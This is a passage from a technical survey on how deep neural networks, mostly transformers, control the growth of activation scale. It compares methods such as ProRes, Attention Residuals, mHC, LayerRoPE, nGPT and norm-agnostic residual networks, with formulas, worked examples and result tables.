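At the largest size, ordinary pre-norm with ProRes did slightly better than LayerNorm Scaling or peri-norm, whether or not those methods also used ProRes. The finished model has no permanent limit on growth, so much of the benefit of controlling scale may come from the early part of training. Activations also grew more linearly with depth under ProRes, whereas pre-norm without it developed exponential growth during the first 20,000 steps.

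The order in which branches become active matters as well. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested several schedules on a 24-layer model with 350 million parameters, trained for 60,000 steps:

| Schedule | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 15.21 |
| Early layers first, complete after 12,000 steps | 14.41 |
| All layers together, complete after 12,000 steps | 15.06 |
| Deep layers first, complete after 12,000 steps | 15.57 |
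| Outputs permanently multiplied by 1/√l | 14.98 |
| Outputs start at 1/√l and rise to full size, early layers first | 14.80 |

If a smaller stream were the only cause of the improvement, activating the deep layers first should have helped too. Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that deep layers learn better once their inputs change less rapidly. The last two rows also support their view that a constraint useful at the start can become too restrictive later.

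They then increased the depth of a small model from 12 to 120 layers without changing its width. ProRes gave the best results overall, and the loss showed almost no spikes. ProRes adds no computation to the finished model, but its schedule has to fit the length of training. At 96 and 120 layers, they reduced T to 500 so that the last branches could become fully active in time.

### Dividing the whole stream

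Another option is to rescale the running sum itself. Reflection, an AI company, does this in Beam, a 52-layer open-weight language model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines the stream after n terms as

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;x_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,h_n$$

where each h is a branch output. The token's initial values have to count as the first term, since the formula would otherwise multiply them by zero. If all terms have a quadratic mean of 1 and are uncorrelated, the stream also stays at 1:

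| Terms in the sum | Scale of an ordinary stream | Scale of Beam's stream | Turn from the latest term, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 45° |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1 | 26.6° |
| 101 | 10 | 1 | 5.7° |

The last column is the same for both because Beam's rule divides old and new terms by the same number. This changes the length of the stream but not its direction. To see what follows for the whole network, compare an ordinary stream with Beam's, using the same weights and the same first term:

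1. As long as the earlier branch outputs match, Beam's stream equals the ordinary one divided by √n.
2. The normalisation layer in front of the next branch cancels this factor, so the branch receives the same input in both networks and produces the same output.
3. The outputs therefore match at every later branch too, and the final normalisation layer removes the last factor before the network computes its scores.

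The two networks compute the same function, apart from rounding and the small constant ε in the normalisation layers, so their weight gradients are also the same. Beam's rule keeps the stored numbers in a convenient range, but it cannot make late layers more influential. The technical report presents this invariance as an advantage because developers can introduce the rule without changing the inputs to the branches.

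The rule also relies on the terms being uncorrelated. If all 101 terms pointed in the same direction, Beam's stream would still reach a scale of 10.

To make every branch equally influential, a designer would have to weight new terms more heavily than old ones. One such rule is

$$x_n = \sqrt{1-a}\;x_{n-1} + \sqrt{a}\;h_n$$

With a = 0.1, each uncorrelated output turns the stream by 18 degrees at any depth. But after 100 branches, the initial token values have shrunk to 0.5% of their original size. With a = 0.5, the rule behaves like the earlier post-norm example, and old information disappears even faster.

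Beam also uses peri-norm. Its output gains start at 1/√52, or about 0.14, while the token's initial values are about 0.014. The first branch output is therefore about ten times as large as the values it is added to. The developers found that the small scale of the early layers did not interfere with learning. They also compute the stream in 32-bit precision.

### Attention Residuals

Attention Residuals let training choose how much each layer receives from every earlier one. The Kimi Team (Guangyu Chen and colleagues, 2026), in *Attention Residuals*, introduced the method to counter what they call dilution, the shrinking share of each output in a growing stream. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer l as

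$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l \cdot N(h_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(q_l \cdot N(h_j)\big)}$$

In this formula, a layer is a single attention or feed-forward branch, and h₀ holds the token's initial values. Each layer has its own learned query vector $q_l$. The weights α are positive and add up to one, so the mixture can't be longer than the longest vector in it. The normalisation inside the exponential prevents outputs from getting a high weight just because they are large.

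Raschka notes in *attention residuals* that the queries start at zero, so every earlier output initially has the same weight. The mixture is then the ordinary sum divided by the number of terms. As with Beam's rule, normalisation cancels that common factor, so the network starts out equivalent to ordinary pre-norm.

Training can then change the ratios. With 101 uncorrelated outputs of unit scale, equal weights make the latest output 0.1 times as large as the sum of the other 100. If training raises the latest output's score to 3 above the rest, its weight becomes 0.17 and each of the others gets 0.008, so its contribution is twice as large as that of the other 100 combined. The next layer can use different weights, so emphasising one output does not permanently erase the others.

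Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a deep model. The block version adds the outputs within each block as usual and applies attention only to the block totals, so it stores fewer vectors. The sum can still grow within a block, but the next block starts a new sum.

In the Kimi Team's main test, which trained a 48-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the scale of the outputs and gradients became more uniform across depth, and performance improved on every task evaluated. In the reading notes *Attention Residuals*, calwoo puts the block version's advantage at 1.25 times the baseline's training compute.

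These results don't separate the effect of a stable scale from that of the learned connections. The method starts out equivalent to pre-norm apart from a common factor, so the improvement more likely comes from the learned weights.

### Hyper-connections and mHC

Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Before each branch, the network combines the streams into one input. Afterwards, it mixes the streams with each other and adds the branch's output to each of them in a learned proportion:

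$$X_{\text{new}} = H_{\text{res}}\,X + H_{\text{post}}^{T}\,F(H_{\text{pre}}\,X)$$

Each row of X is one stream. $H_{\text{pre}}$ holds the weights for reading, $H_{\text{post}}$ holds the weights for writing, and $H_{\text{res}}$ is a 4×4 matrix that mixes the streams.

Information from an early layer passes through all the later mixing matrices, so their effects multiply. If the entries are positive and every row adds up to 1.1, equal streams grow by a factor of 3,000 after 84 multiplications. If every row adds up to 0.9, they shrink by a factor of about 7,000. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports growth like this in a language model with 27 billion parameters. The gain of the combined matrices peaked at about 3,000, and the loss suddenly rose around step 12,000.

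Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, makes each mixing matrix doubly stochastic. This means that no entry is negative and that every row and column adds up to one. For two streams, an example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

A doubly stochastic matrix can turn streams with values of 1 and 3 into 1.2 and 2.8, which keeps their mean at 2. No such matrix can increase the total length of the streams. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this guarantee holds at any depth.

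To produce these matrices, Xie, Wei and colleagues make all entries positive and then rescale the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, but the gain of the combined matrices stayed below about 1.6. The final loss was 0.021 lower than that of an ordinary residual network. With four streams, the method increased training time by 6.7%.

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
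|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| MATH, competition problems | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary network was already present with unconstrained hyper-connections. The constraint mainly makes them stable.

It is less clear how much mHC mixes the streams. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, examined a trained 28-layer model and found that its mixing matrices had stayed close to the identity matrix, which would leave each stream unchanged. They attribute this to the constraint. In the example above, mixing reduces the difference between the streams from 2 to 1.6, and 56 such steps would almost eliminate it. Training can avoid this loss of information by keeping the matrices close to the identity.

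### Why Motif 3 still had outliers

Doubly stochastic matrices stop the mixing from amplifying what is already in the streams, but they don't limit what the branches add, so the streams can still grow as these additions accumulate. With only one stream, the constraint forces the mixing matrix to be 1, which gives ordinary pre-norm.

*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a 53-layer model by Motif Technologies, describes this problem. In the original mHC, the weights for writing are

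$$H_{\text{post}} = 2\,\sigma(z)$$

where σ is the sigmoid and z depends on the token. When z is zero, the network adds the branch's output at its normal size, but a large z can nearly double it. At Motif 3's depth, repeated amplification of this kind led to more and more extreme activations.

The developers therefore replaced the 2 with a number that falls gradually from 2 to 1 during training. By the end, the network can no longer add a branch's output at more than its normal size. According to the report, this limited the build-up of outliers without clipping any activations.

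The new limit on the writing weights removes one source of amplification but does not guarantee a stable scale, because it does not control the size of the branch output itself. Motif 3 normalises the inputs to its branches, and training could compensate for smaller writing weights by enlarging the last matrix in each branch.

### LayerRoPE and the case for a wider stream

Srivastava and Kanan argue that growth is not harmful in itself, and that each branch should instead adjust what it reads and writes to its depth. Their method, LayerRoPE, applies one set of learned multipliers to a branch's normalised input and another to its output:

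$$x_{\text{new}} = x + g^{\text{write}}_l \odot F\big(g^{\text{read}}_l \odot N(x)\big), \qquad g_l = e^{\alpha}\,l^{\,\beta}\,R_l\,\gamma$$

All layers share the vector γ. Two learned numbers, α and β, control how its size changes with depth, and $R_l$ rotates pairs of its entries by angles that also depend on depth. Attention and feed-forward branches have separate parameters. The method's name comes from RoPE, a common method that uses similar rotations to mark a token's position in a text.

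Both exponents β start at −0.5, so the multipliers initially shrink with depth as 1/√l, the same factor that LayerNorm Scaling uses. During training, the reading exponents stay negative but the writing exponents become positive. In the 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, the writing multiplier was 6 to 25 times as large in the last layer as in the first.

As a result, the stream's final variance was 4 times that of ordinary pre-norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. When Srivastava and Kanan added LayerRoPE to peri-norm, the variance rose 94-fold. The corresponding ratios in root mean square (RMS) are 2, 3.7 and 9.7.

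The Beam example shows that scaling the whole stream by a common factor cannot help, because normalisation would cancel it. LayerRoPE instead changes the relative sizes of the layers' outputs. If branch outputs were otherwise uncorrelated and of constant size, multiplying the nth output by n would raise the relative update size of the 48th from about 0.14 to 0.25. But deep branches receive smaller inputs, which reduce their outputs, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

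An ordinary pre-norm network can already represent the same functions, because it has a separate learned gain in front of every branch and the last weight matrix of a branch could absorb the writing multiplier. LayerRoPE's advantage must therefore come from making good settings easier to reach in training. In a test on a 134-million-parameter model that already used peri-norm, changing only the size of the multipliers gave about 80% of the full improvement in loss, so the rotations seem less important.

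#### The comparison with other methods

Srivastava and Kanan trained Llama-style models at five sizes, using 80 tokens per parameter. At the four smaller sizes, they doubled or halved the peak learning rate for each method until the loss was worse on both sides of the best value. For the largest size, they extrapolated the best rate from the smaller models. All methods used the same data in the same order, and LayerRoPE's other settings stayed fixed.

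| Method at 1.3 billion parameters | Peak learning rate | Average accuracy | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 0.002 | 48.0% | 21.0 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 0.008 | 50.9% | 16.7 |
| Peri-norm | 0.008 | 51.6% | 15.7 |
| LayerRoPE | 0.032 | 52.6% | 14.0 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. LayerRoPE also had the lowest loss at all five sizes. Srivastava and Kanan fit curves to the results and estimate that LayerRoPE reaches the loss of the largest pre-norm model with 3.4 times less compute. This loss lies between those of their two largest LayerRoPE models, so the estimate is an interpolation.

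The 3.4-fold saving is relative to pre-norm, the weakest method in the table. LayerRoPE's accuracy is only one percentage point higher than peri-norm's, based on a single run per method. Three random seeds at the two smallest sizes all favoured LayerRoPE, but the largest size had no such check.

The extrapolated learning rates add uncertainty. In a separate, shorter test at 1.3 billion parameters, pre-norm was stable only up to a rate of 0.0005, a quarter of the 0.002 used in the main comparison. That test raised the rate to its peak much faster, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if 0.002 was too high for pre-norm, the main comparison overstates LayerRoPE's saving.

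None of the models in the main comparison used weight decay or gradient clipping, which limits unusually large gradients, though developers of large models commonly use both. Clipping can prevent some training failures, so LayerRoPE's advantage in stability might be smaller in practice.

Srivastava and Kanan also trained models with 6.7 billion parameters, all at the same untuned learning rate. The final losses were 2.545 for pre-norm, 2.514 for peri-norm, 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling and 2.377 for LayerRoPE. Each run used only 11.7 billion tokens, far fewer than a model of this size normally needs, so these losses are weak evidence about fully trained models.

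#### Depth up to 512 layers

To test very deep networks, Srivastava and Kanan kept the width at 128 and increased the number of layers from 48 to 512. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, and its loss fell over almost the whole range. LayerNorm Scaling and peri-norm got worse beyond 96 layers, while pre-norm stopped improving after 256. DeepNet, an older method for training very deep transformers, improved with every increase in depth.

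The first comparison used one learning rate for all methods. Srivastava and Kanan then searched for the best rate for each method at each depth, with one seed per setting. LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss. The other two methods still deteriorated beyond 96 layers, so an unsuitable learning rate is unlikely to be the cause.

Because of the narrow width, this result may not apply fully to ordinary models. Beam, for example, has a width of 5,120 and only 52 layers. When Chen, Xu and colleagues tested wider models of up to 120 layers, peri-norm did better than LayerNorm Scaling at the greatest depths. The depth at which a method begins to fail may therefore depend on width and other settings.

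LayerRoPE also improved small image classifiers and looped language models, which apply the same layers several times. In one looped model, LayerRoPE lowered perplexity from 12.49 to 12.09, even though the length of the repeatedly updated activations reached about 10⁹, compared with 10³ without it. This is strong evidence that a large absolute scale is not harmful in itself, at least when the network normalises the inputs to its branches.

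### Methods in recent open-weight models

Recent open-weight models differ in how they control growth along the residual stream. All three models in the table activate only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | Peri-norm and a depth-scaled residual |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13 billion | mHC with a falling write limit |
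| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | Block Attention Residuals |

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) groups the outputs of eight branches, or four transformer layers, into each block. It also keeps a learned gain in the normalisation that determines the attention weights, because the gain improved results. Kimi K3 probably uses Attention Residuals as well. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that this component gives a small but consistent improvement, with an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in inference.

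These choices do not show which method is best, because the models also differ in size, data and attention design. LayerRoPE dates from October 2026, probably too late for any of their developers to have considered it.

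## Networks that account for magnitude explicitly

A neural network can run at any activation scale if its builder adjusts every part to match. Philipp gives a general method for this, which supports his view that scale stability matters only for networks built from standard parts and settings. Other researchers have designed networks that calculate the scale in advance, enforce it during training or store it as a separate number.

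### Rescaling a network without changing its results

The recipe uses a constant c and replaces every layer f(x) with

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{1}{c}\,f(c\,x)$$

It also divides the network's inputs by c and multiplies the outputs by c just before the loss. Each new layer receives values that are 1/c times the original ones, multiplies them by c, does the original computation and divides the result by c. With c = 0.01, every value in the network becomes 100 times larger, but the loss is unchanged for any input and any weights. The weight gradients are also unchanged, so training follows the same path.

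Consider a network with one hidden value, tanh(w₁x), and output w₂ tanh(w₁x). The loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target of 2. The middle column below uses the recipe with c = 0.01. In the last column, the stored weights are also 100 times larger, and each layer multiplies them by c before using them.

| Quantity | Original | Larger values | Larger values and weights |
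|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Hidden value | 0.762 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| w₂ | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| Output | 2.28 | 228 | 228 |
| Output as the loss receives it | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Gradient for w₂ | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.00217 |
| Learning rate for gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Change in w₂ after one step | −0.0217 | −0.0217 | −2.17 |

In the middle column, an unadjusted tanh would receive an input of 0.5 × 200 = 100 and saturate. With the adjustment, it receives 1, as in the original network.

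Both gradient descent and Adam need a new learning rate when the weights change, but not when only the values do. In the last column, the gradient is 100 times smaller, and the step has to be 100 times larger to change the weight by the same proportion. Gradient descent therefore needs a learning rate 1/c² = 10,000 times higher. Adam's steps do not depend on the size of the gradient, so its learning rate has to rise only by a factor of 1/c = 100. The small constant in Adam's denominator has to shrink by a factor of 100 to match the gradients. In versions of AdamW that multiply weight decay by the learning rate, the decay coefficient has to shrink by the same factor.

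The constant can also differ between layers. A designer could make the values grow or shrink tenfold at every layer and still get the same trained function. If the weights change too, each layer needs its own learning rate. Philipp considers separate learning rates legitimate because Adam and other methods already adapt the step size for each parameter.

In a simple demonstration with five-layer ReLU networks that used batch normalisation, multiplying all the inputs by a constant left the test error unchanged, because the first normalisation layer cancels the constant.

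The recipe works only if the designer knows the right constant multiplier. In a real network, the scale differs between inputs and drifts during training, so a multiplier that fits at the start may not fit later.

### Predicting the scale before training

Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing Signal Propagation to Close the Performance Gap in Unnormalized ResNets*, replaced the measurements of batch normalisation with a calculation. Their normaliser-free ResNets are residual convolutional networks with blocks of the form

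$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \alpha\, f_l\!\left(\frac{x_l}{\beta_l}\right)$$

They design each branch f so that its output initially has the same variance as its input. Dividing the stream by β, its predicted standard deviation, gives the branch an input with variance 1. Each block then adds α² to the stream's variance, and the next β is the square root of the new variance. They use α = 0.2, so over 25 blocks the variance grows from 1 to 2 and β grows from 1 to 1.41. The prediction starts again whenever the network moves to a lower image resolution.

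The first version did not behave as predicted, because ReLU creates constant offsets in later neurons. The size of each offset depends on the average of the neuron's row of weights, which is slightly above or below zero in a random matrix. Under the He rule, a weighted sum of ReLU outputs has an expected mean square of 1, of which 0.68 is variance between inputs and 0.32 is offset. In a 600-layer network, the offsets accumulated until they exceeded the variance.

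Brock and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average of each row from its weights and then setting the row to a fixed variance. The resulting weights are

$$\hat W_{ij} = \gamma\,\frac{W_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{N}}$$

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of row i and N is the fan-in. For ReLU, γ² is 2.93. It is larger than the He rule's 2 because it has to make up for the missing offset. The network repeats this operation at every training step, so the rows cannot drift back.

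With 288 layers, the networks reached these accuracies on ImageNet:

| Network | Standard training | With extra regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Normaliser-free | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| SkipInit, which starts every branch with an output of zero | 76.3% | 78.7% |

The extra regularisation randomly disables neurons and whole branches. Batch-normalised networks gain less from it, probably because the noise in their batch averages already regularises them. Two of the five normaliser-free runs with standard training collapsed, and the table omits them. A lower learning rate prevented the collapses but reduced accuracy.

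A predicted scale has a clear advantage over batch normalisation when batches are small. After short training, a 50-layer normaliser-free network scored 69.9% with both 1,024 and four images per batch. The version with batch normalisation scored 70.9% with 1,024 images per batch and 55.7% with four.

The prediction did not have to stay accurate during training. Brock and colleagues let training change extra gains and offsets freely, without updating β, and found no loss of stability. For these networks, getting the scale right at the start seems to matter more than tracking it afterwards.

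### Making every operation preserve magnitude

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, studied networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. In their starting design, activations and weights kept growing until the end of training, even though every block contained normalisation layers. The main path between blocks had none. Adding normalisation there made the images much worse, so they changed the network's operations instead.

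For a weighted sum, they divide each neuron's incoming weights by the length of that weight vector. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, the output then has the same expected magnitude as the inputs, whatever the weights. For SiLU, they divide the output by 0.596, its quadratic mean for normally distributed inputs at unit scale. They replace the addition of a stream x and a branch output b with a weighted sum:

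$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{(1-t)\,x + t\,b}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2 + t^2}}$$

The best value of t in the main blocks was 0.3. At this value, a block output that is uncorrelated with the stream turns the stream by about 23 degrees at any depth, and the stream stays at unit scale.

These changes stopped the values from growing but made the weights grow faster. If a network divides a weight vector by its length before using it, the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, so every step makes the vector longer. Suppose a vector starts with a length of 1 and each step has a length of 0.1. After 300 steps, the vector has a length of √(1 + 300 × 0.01) = 2, and the same step turns it only half as far. This has the same effect as halving the learning rate, though the size of the reduction differs between layers.

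Karras and colleagues therefore reset every weight vector to a standard length before each training step. After that, training no longer slowed down by itself, so they had to add an explicit schedule that lowers the learning rate.

The next table shows the effect of each change on FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images.

| Version, each building on the one above | FID (lower is better) |
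|---|---|
| Simplified starting design | 6.96 |
| Learned layers preserve magnitude | 3.75 |
| Weights reset before every step | 3.02 |
| Group normalisation removed | 2.71 |
| Activation functions and additions preserve magnitude | 2.56 |

Computation rose by only about 2% from the first row to the last. The first two changes are the most informative, because they affect little besides magnitude and account for most of the improvement. Removing group normalisation coincided with several other design changes.

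The calculation for weighted sums assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose a neuron has 64 inputs, each with a weight of 1/8, so that its weight vector has length 1. Uncorrelated inputs of size 1 give an output of size about 1, but identical inputs of size 1 give an output of size 8. Karras and colleagues kept a few weak normalisation layers because they slightly improved the images, and they suspect that these layers counteract such correlations. They also had to add a learned gain at the end of the network, because the correct output does not always have unit scale.

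In *Exploring Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers*, Bill, Perez Jensen and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to small transformers that generate images, and extended the rules for weighted sums and additions to inputs of any magnitude. Attention needs no correction to prevent growth because it outputs a weighted average, which cannot be larger than the values that go into it. The average can be much smaller, though, as when 100 uncorrelated vectors of unit scale are averaged equally and the result has a scale of 0.1.

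| Version, each building on the one above | FID, smaller model | FID, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 99.4 | 103.8 |
| Attention scores based on angles only | 99.1 | 102.8 |
| All operations preserve magnitude | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| Weights reset after every step | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| Normalisation layers removed | 86.7 | 91.6 |

Almost all of the improvement came from preserving magnitude. Resetting the weights did not help, although it had helped in Karras and colleagues' networks. The final version took 8.5% longer to train for the same number of steps, so part of the gain would disappear at equal training time. The high FID scores show that the models' images were far from realistic.

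### Fixed multipliers on every operation

Unit Scaling, a method for training in low-precision number formats, attaches a constant multiplier to every operation so that activations, weights and gradients start with a variance of one. *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2024) later combined it with μP's rules for changing a network's width.

The combination relies on the rescaling argument. The table gives two descriptions of a hidden weight matrix with fan-in n, trained with Adam at a base learning rate of η.

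| Setting | μP | u-μP |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in front of the matrix | 1 | 1/√n |
| Standard deviation of the initial weights | 1/√n | 1 |
| Learning rate | η/n | η/√n |

With a fan-in of 1,024, u-μP stores weights 32 times larger, divides them by 32 whenever it uses them, and raises the learning rate by a factor of 32. Both columns therefore describe the same training process, but u-μP's stored weights have unit scale, and the remaining operations have multipliers chosen for inputs of unit scale.

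This makes the settings easier to tune. Under μP, one setting controls the initial size of all the weights. Feed-forward values grow in proportion to it, but attention scores grow with its square because they depend on two weight matrices. The setting's best value also depends on the learning rate. Blake and colleagues instead give each operation its own adjustable multiplier, with a default of 1. In small Llama-style models, nine runs that varied only the learning rate, with the multipliers left at 1, were enough to come close to the best loss. Standard μP also required a search over its other settings.

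They had not assumed that unit scale would be best for learning, so this is some of the more direct evidence that it is. But it does not hold everywhere. When they prepared a larger training run on different data, the best setting for the balance between attention and feed-forward branches was a quarter of the default value.

In that run, models with 7 billion parameters averaged 46.4% over six benchmarks with u-μP and 45.3% with a standard set-up. Blake and colleagues tuned the settings only for u-μP, so the small difference is weak evidence of which method is better. The u-μP model also had a higher loss for most of training and caught up near the end.

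The multipliers add almost no computation, but they are constants, so nothing corrects the scale if training changes it. Most values stayed near one during training, but the inputs to the last matrix of each attention and feed-forward branch grew. Blake and colleagues also had to remove the learned gains from the normalisation layers to keep the best learning rate stable across widths.

### Keeping every vector at a fixed length

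*nGPT* (2024) introduced a transformer in which all the vectors in the weight matrices and the residual stream have length one and so lie on a sphere. Unit length differs from unit scale, which means a root mean square of one. In a network of width 1,024, a vector of length one has a root mean square of 1/32, or about 0.03.

Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, describe the current version. After each attention branch, the network updates the stream h as follows, where $h_A$ is the branch's output at length one:

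$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \alpha_A \odot (h_A - h)\big)$$

The feed-forward branches follow the same rule. Each neuron has its own learned step size in α, which starts at 0.1. At 0.1, an output at right angles to the stream turns it by 6.3 degrees. Like post-norm, this method normalises the stream after each addition, but its small steps preserve far more of the earlier information. After 24 such updates, 86% of the starting vector would remain, compared with 1/4,096 in the earlier post-norm example.

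Because all lengths are fixed, nGPT needs learned multipliers wherever absolute scale matters. Without a multiplier, every output score would lie between −1 and 1, since it is the dot product of two unit vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the softmax could then give no token a probability above about 0.015%. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's score by a learned number. In attention, it multiplies the dot products by the square root of the head's width, whereas an ordinary transformer divides by it. It also enlarges the values that enter activation functions such as SiLU.

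These multipliers can introduce a new kind of drift. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the average multiplier on the output scores grew throughout 4 trillion tokens of training. The gradient that enters the rest of the network grows in proportion to this multiplier, so the drift acted like an unplanned change in the learning rate. Loshchilov and Ginsburg now divide the multipliers by their average in the backward pass but leave them unchanged in the forward pass.

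*nGPT* reported that the design needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard transformer to reach the same accuracy. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found a smaller saving in more recent tests on six sizes of a hybrid model, which combines attention with Mamba-2 layers, another way of passing information between tokens. At the largest size, with 30 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, nGPT reached the ordinary model's loss with about half as many tokens. Its final loss on held-out text was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the ordinary model, though each step took about 6% longer.

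This comparison does not isolate the effect of fixed lengths, because the two models also used different optimiser settings and learning-rate schedules. A modified version of Adam alone reduced the number of training tokens nGPT needed by 15% to 20%. Loshchilov and Ginsburg attribute most of the improvement to the normalised design together with its training recipe, but they did not test every component separately.

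### Storing magnitude and direction separately

The designs so far hold the magnitude at a planned value. In June 2026 the AI company Zyphra proposed a network that lets it vary but keeps it out of the branches' way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* writes the residual stream as

$$R = \rho\,\bar R$$

where ρ is the stream's quadratic mean and R̄ is the same vector rescaled to a quadratic mean of one. The aim is for each branch to turn the stream by an amount that does not depend on ρ.

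The obvious way to achieve this is to multiply the branch's output by the current scale:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + \rho\,f(\bar R) = \rho\,\big(\bar R + f(\bar R)\big)$$

The new direction now depends only on the old direction, but training with this rule was highly unstable. Early in training, a branch's output often points in nearly the same direction as its input. If each output is half of R̄, each update multiplies the stream by 1.5, and after 36 branches the stream would be 2.2 million times larger. In an ordinary network, where the outputs do not grow with the stream, the same 36 outputs would enlarge it only from 1 to 19. The growth also made gradients in later layers many orders of magnitude larger than those in earlier layers, so the early layers barely learned.

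The solution was to remove the part of the output that is parallel to the stream, which only changes the stream's length. Suppose the direction is R̄ = (1, −1, 1, −1) and the branch outputs (3, −1, 1, −3). The full update then has these steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the output. Here the mean is already zero.
2. Remove the parallel part, (2, −2, 2, −2), which leaves (1, 1, −1, −1).
3. Rescale the remainder to a quadratic mean of one, because it can be very small early in training. In this example it already has that size.
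4. Multiply it by αm. The number α is a learned maximum for the layer, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's direction. With αm = 0.5, the update is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5).
5. Add the update to R̄, which gives (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5), with a quadratic mean of 1.118.
6. Divide the result by 1.118 to get the new direction, and multiply ρ by 1.118.

The update turns the stream by 26.6 degrees, whether ρ is 1 or 1,000. Growth is now predictable as well, since each update multiplies ρ by exactly

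$$\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 m^2}$$

The network stores the logarithm of ρ in high precision. The values of α start at 1/√l for layer l. If m were always 1, ρ would then initially grow like the scale of an ordinary stream that receives uncorrelated outputs of unit size.

At the end, the network computes the cosine between the final direction and a vector for each token in the vocabulary, then multiplies the cosines by the magnitude ρ to get the output scores. If two tokens have cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, a ρ of 5 makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second, and a ρ of 20 makes it 55 times as likely. A larger magnitude therefore makes the model more confident, whereas an ordinary transformer discards the magnitude in its final normalisation layer.

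The developers compared five norm-agnostic networks with the ordinary 18- to 40-layer models mentioned earlier. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* gives the following reductions in training loss relative to ordinary residual networks:

| Layers | Width | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,408 | 0.0118 |
| 22 | 1,280 | 0.0189 |
| 28 | 1,120 | 0.0220 |
| 34 | 1,024 | 0.0219 |
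| 40 | 928 | 0.0285 |

The benefit generally grows with depth, as the developers expected. In the ordinary networks, the stream became up to about 120 times larger than in the corresponding norm-agnostic network. The gap was largest in the 18-layer model, where the reduction in loss was smallest, so stream size alone does not explain the higher loss. The new design also adds a token-dependent gate and changes how the model computes its output scores, and either change could account for part of the improvement.

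One measurement does support the argument that ordinary branches do worse because they have no access to a token's scale. The developers grouped tokens whose streams pointed in similar directions and compared the streams' sizes. In the 18-layer ordinary model, the 10th percentile was 0.72 times the group's average and the 90th percentile was 1.30 times. An output sized for an average token would therefore be 38% too large for a token at the 10th percentile and 23% too small for one at the 90th. These errors are noticeable, but much smaller than the hundredfold differences in overall scale might suggest.

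Explicit magnitudes can also reduce computation. Because α and m are available before a branch runs, the network can skip the branch for tokens whose direction it would barely change. Skipping 40% of the computations raised the 22-layer model's loss by 0.039, compared with about 0.088 in an ordinary network with a separate learned rule for skipping. Skipping 20% and using the saved computation to train on more data gave practically the same loss as not skipping (2.388 in both cases), while each token used 16% fewer parameters.

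### What explicit control costs

These designs set the scale at different times, and their costs differ accordingly.

| Design | When it sets the scale | Added cost | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser-free ResNets | Before training | None after training | Weights in each row must average zero |
| Magnitude-preserving diffusion networks | At every training step | About 2% more computation, or 8.5% more time in the transformer version | Assumes uncorrelated values |
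| u-μP | Before training | Almost none | Does not correct later drift |
| nGPT | At every training step and for every token | About 6% more time | All weight vectors have the same length |
| Norm-agnostic network | For every token | A few operations and about 45,000 parameters per branch at width 1,408 | Branches cannot lengthen the stream directly |

These methods all add little computation, but finding suitable settings can take much more effort. For nGPT, Loshchilov and Ginsburg made one of the constants that set the learning rate half as large for their largest model as for their smallest, and used separate multipliers for some groups of weights. They based those multipliers on experiments with smaller models and lacked the resources to check them at full size. u-μP is the exception, since it is designed to reduce this kind of tuning.

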